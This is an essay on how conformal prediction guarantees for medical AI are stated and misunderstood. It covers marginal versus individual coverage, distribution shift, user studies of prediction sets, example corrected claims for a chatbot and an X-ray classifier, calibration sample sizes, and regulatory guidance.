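These replies make a good case for telling decision makers how uncertain a prediction is, but they don't establish that a conformal set is the best way to do it. The decision in Gelman's example requires a probability, and a conformal set doesn't give one for each of its members. A doctor given a set containing heartburn and heart attack would want to know how likely each is.

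Hullman's own case for prediction sets is modest. She imagines a doctor diagnosing a skin condition with help from a neural network. A single suggestion may anchor the doctor too strongly. A set may bring up a condition that a hurried doctor would have missed, but it may also distract with conditions that don't apply. A set whose size varies also shows how uncertain the model is, which a fixed list of the top five diagnoses does not. She agrees with Recht's list of limitations, but thinks a set's value depends on how people use it and what they would have used instead. She also says he seems to overlook versions of the method that calibrate separately for different classes or come closer to coverage for individuals.

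A year later, Hullman was still undecided. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), she, Wu and colleagues write that the value of conformal sets for human decisions "remains elusive", because the relationship between coverage and what decision makers want is unclear. Gelman is a co-author, and they thank Cherian for comments on a draft.

### Four mistakes in medical papers

Hullman's 2024 post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* lists four misconceptions she came across while reading about medical applications. She presents them as an addition to existing lists of mistakes about p-values and confidence intervals.

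The first is that conformal prediction measures the uncertainty for an individual patient. Her example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that calls for AI systems to report their uncertainty. It stresses that each patient is unique and that all of them should get reliable advice, and then recommends conformal prediction as a tool for "personalized measures of uncertainty". Hullman thinks the mistake comes from confusing the conformal set with its coverage. The set depends on the individual patient, because the model uses the patient's image or records to build it, but the 90% coverage is an average over patients.

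A reader asked Hullman whether he could say that a particular case "cannot be classified" at the 90% level. She thought this was fine, as long as nobody took it to mean that the true probability for that case was known. Doctors can therefore still say something useful about an individual, such as "the system could not narrow this down to one diagnosis at its 90% setting", because this describes what the system did.

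The second misconception she describes is about the score, which measures how badly a particular answer fits a case, according to the model. Some papers instead describe it as a measure of how strange the case is, as though it could detect distribution shift. If someone gives a chest X-ray classifier a photograph of a dog, the classifier still has to divide 100% among its diagnoses, and it might well give 99% to pneumonia. Pneumonia then scores 0.01, which looks like an excellent fit. The naive Bayes model for kidney disease behaved this way in Boston, where it kept returning single diagnoses while its coverage fell sharply.

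The third mistake is to think that newer methods are robust to shift without further assumptions. Even the method of Gibbs and colleagues, which Hullman believes assumes the least, requires the user to choose a class of functions that covers the shifts of interest. A hospital that includes age bands in this class can keep its coverage when the age mix of its patients changes. If it then buys a new scanner, the age bands don't help. The hospital would have had to know beforehand that scanners might matter.

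The remaining misconception, implied in some sceptical papers, is that every conformal method loses coverage under shift or for subgroups. Hullman rightly objects that some methods provide coverage by class, by group or under specified kinds of shift, although each requires more data, larger prediction sets or stronger assumptions, as described earlier.

Hullman's list shows which errors occur but not how common they are, because she doesn't count the papers that make each one and identifies only the *Nature Medicine* commentary. One reader of the post, who predicts individual patients' costs from health insurance claims, replied that coverage had been very good over long periods, even though he had expected Covid to ruin it. He gave no figures, but his experience suggests that coverage can hold up without a proof.

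### Critics who keep the theorem

Kladny and colleagues object mainly to how researchers use the theorem to reassure people. They fear that relying on the average guarantee will "foster an unwarranted sense of safety", contribute to misdiagnosis and eventually lead doctors and the public to lose trust in medical AI. They ask for communication standards and reporting practices that state what people can expect from a deployed system. Mehrtens and colleagues make a similar complaint about subgroups, which they illustrate with their skin clinic example.

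The wording may matter to regulators as well as doctors. Kladny and colleagues mention FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, which requires models to report calibrated uncertainty. A manufacturer could present a conformal guarantee as proof that its model meets such a requirement, and an official would then have to know what the 90% is averaged over.

Even these critics use the strong wording. They write in their abstract that conformal sets "are guaranteed to contain the true label with any desired probability". In the introduction they say that this holds "for any new patient case", which a doctor could easily read as a promise about each patient. Their formula makes the averages explicit a few pages later. If researchers warning about this guarantee introduce it this way, others probably do so out of habit rather than to exaggerate.

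Azizi and colleagues criticise the guarantee even though they could claim it for their own method, CLEAR. CLEAR produces intervals for numerical predictions such as house prices. It separates noise in the data from uncertainty due to having too little data, and tunes the balance between the two. They prove the usual marginal guarantee for a version that reserves some data only for calibration. But they recommend a version that uses the same data for tuning and calibration because they expect it to give better intervals in practice, even though the proof doesn't cover it.

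In an appendix, they conclude that marginal guarantees "say very little about the overall quality of an uncertainty quantification method". One reason is that exchangeability is often unrealistic, since people train models on past data and use them on future cases. In one of their simulations, a simple conformal method with a 90% target covered at most about 70% of cases far from the centre of the data. Overall coverage would fall if such cases became more common.

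Their other reason is that marginal coverage doesn't ensure that a system ranks cases correctly by uncertainty, which a hospital needs if it sends its most uncertain cases to a specialist. Imagine a program that ignores the patient and returns either the full set of possible diagnoses, with 90% probability, or an empty set. It has exactly 90% coverage, but the size of its sets depends only on chance. It also has 90% coverage for each individual patient, so even this stronger property, which many critics ask for, would not by itself make a system useful.

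Azizi and colleagues overstate their own case in one place. They tested CLEAR on house sales in Ames, Iowa, using later sales as the test data, and write that it had better marginal coverage than conformal baselines. But the conformal baseline did at least as well as CLEAR in each of the four experiments they report. With a 90% target, the baseline covered 88% to 90% of sales and CLEAR covered 88% to 89%. The baseline therefore stayed close to the target despite the change over time.

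### Can a limitations section correct a title?

Defenders can fairly say that most of these papers disclose their limits. Ulmer and colleagues, for example, warn about a false sense of security, as noted earlier, and state that the guarantee holds in expectation and not necessarily for each sample. But both points come after the conclusion, under ethical considerations. Neither is in the abstract, where the word "guarantees" appears three times.

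A limitations section is enough for a reviewer or another specialist, who will look for the assumptions and knows that "guarantee" is a technical term. It doesn't help someone who reads only the title and abstract, as busy doctors and journalists often do. Other people who write about the method can also leave out the qualifications. The *Nature Medicine* commentary described an average as personal, even though its writers were presumably well informed.

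Readers don't expect a title to list assumptions, so "guarantee" is justified in a title such as Mohri and Hashimoto's, which says that guarantees exist but not what they cover. Brevity doesn't justify leaving a condition out of a sentence that is false without it. Any abstract has room for "Prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of patients on average, if new patients resemble the calibration cases." An abstract that instead promises the correct diagnosis for each patient is wrong, even if the paper corrects the claim later.

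### What people do with prediction sets

Whether readers are misled is an empirical question, separate from whether the sentences are accurate. Hullman knows of a handful of controlled studies in which people used prediction sets, including one from her laboratory, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, which she describes in another post.

Participants labeled images. Some had no help, while others saw the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a stated coverage of 95%. Half of the comparison used images like those in the model's training data, and the other half used images that the researchers had altered to make them unfamiliar to the model. The researchers measured accuracy and how far each incorrect label was from the correct one in a hierarchy of concepts.

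| Images | Average set size, easy images | Average set size, hard images | Accuracy with conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 11 | About 30 | Little better than with the top one or top ten answers, and worse for some types of image |
| Altered | About 17 | About 61 | Slightly better than with the top one or top ten answers |

Surprisingly, sets of 61 labels helped people, and some participants saw sets of more than 100. The sets probably helped because they included the right label more often. For the altered images in the experiment, 95% of the conformal sets included it, compared with 83% of the top-ten lists, and the top answer was right 70% of the time. The longer lists may have helped people whatever they thought of the guarantee.

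The 95% figure also means that the stated coverage was true for the images participants saw. Hullman says the study would ideally have included cases in which it was false, but the researchers would have had to pick images very selectively. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when people trust a guarantee that has failed, which is what the critics worry about most.

A second experiment, a preregistered randomised trial, was more favourable. One of the researchers quoted its abstract in a comment on Hullman's reply to Recht. People who received conformal sets were more accurate than people who received fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. Since the guarantee was the same, the advantage presumably came from the varying size of the sets. This supports Hullman's view that set size is informative, but it can't show whether the word "guarantee" helps or harms.

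Hullman's account and the quoted abstract both report how well people performed, but not what they took 95% coverage to mean. These two experiments therefore don't test the premise that readers misunderstand the guarantee. Hullman would have preferred to study medical decisions, but it was hard to get access to physicians and the lead author needed to graduate. Labelling images is a low-stakes task, and people may read a guarantee more carefully when a patient's health depends on it, or have less time to do so.

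Comments on Hullman's posts provide some anecdotal evidence of misreading. One reader, who had followed conformal prediction for some time, described it as sorting cases into X, Y and "too close to call", with X and Y each subject to the specified error rate. The marginal guarantee doesn't ensure those separate error rates, as the earlier example of single-class and two-class sets showed. Another reader warned in the same discussion that people would make this mistake. But the word "guarantee" doesn't always create trust. A third reader, new to the subject, wrote that it led him to expect pedantic calculations from silly premises.

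A fairly simple experiment could test the effect of the wording. Researchers would show two groups of doctors the same cases with the same prediction sets. They would tell one group that each set is guaranteed to contain the correct diagnosis with 90% probability, and the other that such sets contain it for 90% of patients on average, though the figure may be lower for some kinds of patient. Each doctor would then estimate how likely a particular single-diagnosis set is to be right and decide whether to order another test. If the first wording raised the share of doctors who apply the 90% to the individual patient from 45% to 60%, a study with about 170 doctors per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Including some cases with coverage well below 90% would also show whether doctors who trusted the guarantee made worse decisions when it failed.

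## How should a conformal claim be stated?

An accurate claim about a conformal system lets the reader work out what the percentage counts, which cases it covers and when it stops applying. Its parts are:

- the population that the calibration cases came from, and the dates
- n, the number of calibration cases
- the version of the model and, for a language model, the prompt
- the person or program that judged correctness
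- the error that the method controls
- α, the tolerated rate of that error
- what the probability averages over
- how often the system abstains or returns an uninformative answer
- the changes that void the claim

Developers already have most of this information because they need it to run the calibration. The two claims corrected below are invented but typical, and the details in the corrected versions are invented too.

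### A chatbot that is "guaranteed to be 90% factual"

Suppose a company advertises that "our medical chatbot is guaranteed to be 90% factual". It uses conformal factuality, so a filter deletes doubtful claims from each answer. An accurate version would be:

> In a trial from January to March 2026, we randomly drew 400 opening questions, one per user, that adults in Britain had sent to our chatbot. Version 4.2 of our model answered them with the same prompt and medical database we use today. Two physicians checked every claim in the answers, and we used their verdicts to set a filter that deletes doubtful claims. On average, over repeated samples of 400 such questions and new questions from the same population, at least 90% of filtered answers contain no claim that the physicians would reject. The 90% includes answers that the filter leaves blank, which were 15% of all answers in our tests.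 The rate may be lower for some topics. The guarantee no longer applies if the users' questions, the model, the prompt, the database or the filter changes.

"90% factual" could mean that 90% of the claims in each answer are true, or that 90% of answers contain only true claims. On the first reading, every ten-claim answer could include a false claim. The company's filter controls the percentage of answers that contain only true claims, so the corrected version counts answers.

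The word "factual" also leaves out who judged the answers. The physicians may have made mistakes, so the corrected version refers to claims they would reject. If a language model had labelled the answers instead, the company should name it and report how often it accepts wrong ones. If 3% of all answers were wrong but accepted, the α + β bound would lower the claimed 90% to 87%.

The company could still describe the average as "guaranteed", since that is what the theorem proves. The corrected version leaves the word out because most customers would take it as a promise about the answer on their screen.

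The random draw matters because physicians picking the questions might have preferred ones with clear answers. Taking one question per user keeps someone who asked about the same rash 60 times from dominating the sample. Follow-up questions depend on earlier answers, so the company used only opening questions and can't advertise the 90% for whole conversations.

Stating n lets a statistician estimate how far this filter's long-run rate is likely to be from the average. The rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points with 400 independent questions, and about five points with 25.

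Of every 100 answers, 15 are blank and up to ten of the other 85 may contain a rejected claim, so a user should expect a rejected claim in up to about 12% of the answers that have any text.

The model version is the part of the claim that takes the most work to keep true, because a new version needs new labels. If two physicians each spend ten minutes on an answer, labelling 400 answers takes them about 133 hours in total. The company can stay on one version for longer, but its users go without the improvements.

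Few people will read a paragraph like this below each answer. A short notice can leave out most details as long as it is true by itself, such as "About one in eight of the answers you see may contain an error, and we can't tell you which." The notice can link to the full claim.

### A classifier with "90% certainty"

The second claim comes from the maker of a chest X-ray classifier: "The shortlist contains your patient's diagnosis with 90% certainty." A hospital that installs the classifier will use one threshold for months, so it needs a claim about that one system rather than an average over calibration draws. Suppose it wants to be 95% sure that long-run coverage is at least 88%, and the maker aims at 90%. The number of calibration cases follows from the normal approximation:

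1. Long-run coverage varies from one calibration to the next. Its mean is about 0.90 and its standard deviation is about √(0.9 × 0.1/n) = 0.3/√n. (The exact distribution is the Beta distribution described earlier.)
2. On a normal curve, 95% of values lie above the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations.
3. The hospital therefore needs 0.90 − 1.645 × 0.3/√n ≥ 0.88.
4. This gives √n ≥ 1.645 × 0.3/0.02 = 24.7, so n must be at least 609.

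Kladny and colleagues give an exact formula for such claims. Suppose the method tolerates an error rate of α and the user would accept α + ε. With n cases, let k be α(n+1) − 1, rounded down. The chance that the system's error rate exceeds α + ε is then at most the probability of k or fewer misses in n cases that each miss with probability α + ε. Here α is 10%, ε is 2% and n is 609, so k is 60 and the probability is 5.6%. The normal approximation is therefore slightly too optimistic, and it takes about 650 cases to bring the chance below 5%. Halving the margin from two points to one would require about four times as many.

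A stricter threshold, set at a higher-ranked calibration score, gives the same assurance with far fewer cases. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes this kind of adjustment.

| Calibration cases | Usual threshold | Chance of coverage below 88% | Stricter threshold | Chance of coverage below 88% | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
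| 50 | 46th smallest | 27% | 49th smallest | 1.3% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 23% | 94th smallest | 3.7% | 93.1% |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 16% | 184th smallest | 4.6% | 91.5% |
| 609 | 549th smallest | 5.6% | 550th smallest | 4.2% | 90.2% |

The drawback is larger prediction sets, which is serious with 50 cases but probably minor with 200. With fewer than 24 cases, even the highest score isn't strict enough.

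Suppose the maker collects 200 cases and uses the 184th smallest score. It could then write:

> We calibrated version 2.1 of the classifier on one chest X-ray from each of 200 adults, chosen at random from those who attended this hospital's emergency department between January and June 2026. Three radiologists labelled each X-ray, and we took the majority diagnosis as correct. We are 95% confident that the installed system's shortlist will include the radiologists' diagnosis for at least 88% of future patients from the same population. In a test on 300 patients from July, it did so for 275 (92%, 95% confidence interval 88% to 94%). The system gave a single diagnosis for 180 of the 300 patients and was wrong for 14 of those 180. It missed three of the 20 patients with a collapsed lung. The hospital should calibrate the system again before using it for children, with another scanner, after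 a software update, or if its mix of patients changes.

The revised claim replaces "certainty" with a rate over future patients, so it no longer guarantees anything about "your patient". The rate is 88% instead of 90% because it now describes one system. The 95% is the share of calibrations for which such a claim would be true. The July test adds direct evidence about this system, with a confidence interval that doesn't depend on how the maker set the threshold.

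Reporting the 14 errors among 180 single diagnoses lets a doctor see how often the system's most decisive outputs were wrong. The result for collapsed lungs is less precise because it comes from only 20 patients, and the system's true coverage could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The maker should still report this result, since a missed collapsed lung can be fatal.

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a different method, selective classification, if the maker wants to guarantee the accuracy of single diagnoses. The system gives its top answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the method bounds the error rate among those answers. The bound holds with a stated probability over the draw of calibration data. The method needs a lot of data because the bound depends on the cases the system doesn't reject. In their tests on tumour tiles, they could guarantee higher accuracies with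 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

### Checks before release

Kotte recommends three steps to developers whose systems either answer or abstain: check whether the target is feasible, choose a bound and a score, and check again when the data change.

The first step is to measure the error rate when the system answers everything. If that rate is above the target, the abstention bound gives the smallest share of inputs that the system must decline. This requires one labelled sample, and it may show that the planned claim cannot be achieved before anyone spends money on calibration.

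A developer in that position can choose a weaker target. When Kotte relaxed the error target from 10% to 30%, the share of systems certified by the best bound rose from almost none to 16% for finding names, 8% for factual questions and 11% for multiple-choice questions. Kotte considers such targets useful for triage when the alternative is no guarantee. That may be right for sorting documents, but a 30% error rate would be hard to justify in a medical chatbot.

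The second step concerns the safety margin for sampling error. The simplest of Kotte's bounds, Hoeffding's, adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the error measured on the n calibration inputs that the system answers. With δ = 0.1 and n = 600, this margin is 5.0 percentage points, so a developer can claim an error rate of at most 10% only if the measured error is 5% or lower. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance of the errors, and its margin is 3.3 points for the same 600 inputs and a measured error of 5%.

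Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the Hoeffding bound certified 51, the Bernstein bound 72, and a third method based on sequential bets 80. The better bounds require little more than some programming, but the score can require more computation. Self-consistency, which compares repeated answers to the same question, was the best score on seven of the eight datasets, and Kotte drew ten answers per question to compute it. The developer also needs separate labelled data to choose the score.

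The third step, checking again under shift, requires labels from the new setting. Kotte also recommends adaptive updates for feasible targets, but his update formula appears to contain an error, discussed earlier, so there is little evidence for that advice. His one-sentence statement of the limits is still a good model for others. It gives the value of δ, the assumption of independent draws and the warning that the guarantees "are voided by shift".

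### Outside data and fresh labels

Eniolade's checklist for medical models has eight criteria. Two concern coverage on external patients, which should be at least 90% and within five percentage points of coverage on the original patients. Others concern accuracy, calibrated probabilities, differences between groups and public code. A model gets two points for meeting a criterion and one for coming close. The five kidney models scored between two and four out of 16.

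The coverage criteria are sensible, but they need more patients than Eniolade had. With 61 original and 97 outside patients, measured coverage would differ between the groups by more than five percentage points about 30% of the time by chance alone, even if true coverage were 90% in both.

The total score also rewards the wrong behaviour, because a model gets full marks for interpretability if it gives a single diagnosis to at least 70% of outside patients. Four of the kidney models did so in Boston, where their coverage fell sharply. XGBoost lost these points because it returned many empty sets, which was the safer response. Set size is worth reporting next to coverage, but a checklist shouldn't count small sets as a success when coverage has failed.

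Testing on later patients from the same hospital is usually cheaper than testing at another site. It can reveal changes over time, but not how well the system would work elsewhere. Mehrtens and colleagues advise recalibrating for a new site, but acknowledge that doing this for every setting could be "a very large burden". A maker that sells to 50 hospitals and needs 200 labelled cases from each would have to collect 10,000.

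Monitoring spreads the labeling work over time. If the hospital in the example has radiologists label 25 randomly chosen X-rays a month, it will have 300 after a year, enough to estimate that year's average coverage to within about three percentage points. At that pace, a slow fall to 85% could go unnoticed for most of the year. The sample has to be random because checking only the cases that doctors complain about will underestimate coverage, and checking only those with a confirmed diagnosis may leave out the hardest ones.

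Kladny and colleagues call for communication standards, which would make all of these claims easier to write. They also want researchers to focus on guarantees for a single calibration. But they don't draft a standard or suggest wording, so every developer still has to write their own.

### What regulators and guidelines ask for

Regulators already ask for many of the parts listed above. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that a device's labelling describe the sources of the test data, the study sites, the sample size and the expertise of whoever determined the correct diagnoses. The labelling should also give performance for important groups of patients and for different sites and equipment, and list all known limitations. In the application, manufacturers should explain how they set any thresholds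 and say whether the model they tested differs from the one they will release.

The FDA also wants confidence intervals for all performance estimates. This would help prevent the common confusion between nominal and measured coverage. A nominal level of 90% is a setting and has no confidence interval, so a manufacturer would have to report measured coverage, such as 275 out of 300. If users can switch between 80%, 90% and 95% settings, they should get results for each.

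The labelling recommendations don't mention conformal prediction or call for manufacturers to state what a probability averages over. A manufacturer could follow them and still write that its device's output contains "the patient's diagnosis with 90% certainty". Following the usability advice might reveal the problem, since FDA wants evidence that users correctly understand and interpret the information they receive. A manufacturer could test whether doctors apply the 90% to individual patients. But the guidance is not binding, and FDA says that "should" in such documents means a recommendation.

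In a separate research project, FDA scientists are still developing methods to quantify the uncertainty of AI devices, show it to users and measure how it affects them. They note that labels based on expert opinion can vary a great deal, which adds to the uncertainty of a device's output.

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) presents 30 recommendations that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on. The one on calibrated uncertainty doesn't specify a method, or whether "calibrated" refers to an average or to something closer to the individual patient. A conformal system with a marginal guarantee could therefore arguably satisfy it.

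Other recommendations in the guideline would limit the damage from such a reading. Lekadir and colleagues want hospitals to evaluate a tool on local patients and recalibrate it if it performs worse there. They also call for periodic audits, for example every year, to find changes in the data and new biases. A manufacturer that cites the guideline to support a conformal guarantee should also be able to show the results of these checks.

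European law regulates claims in more general terms and doesn't mention conformal prediction in either of the two laws that apply here. The Medical Device Regulation prohibits labels, instructions and advertising that may mislead users or patients about a device's safety or performance. A promise of 90% certainty for each patient could well count as misleading. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. That would seem to require a warning about distribution shift. Courts and regulators would have to decide both questions.

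For medical devices, high-risk status under the AI Act depends on whether an outside body has to assess the product, so Lekadir and colleagues simplify when they write that the Act classifies all healthcare AI tools as high risk. A general-purpose chatbot that answers health questions may fall outside both the high-risk rules and the medical device rules if its maker doesn't present it as a medical device.

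Frequent recalibration creates a regulatory problem because each new threshold changes how an authorised device behaves. The FDA allows manufacturers to describe some changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan, so they don't need a new application each time. Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that such a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. For the X-ray classifier, the plan could specify how each hospital selects its 200 patients, who labels the images, which calibration score becomes the threshold, and how low coverage may fall in a follow-up test before the hospital must stop using the system.
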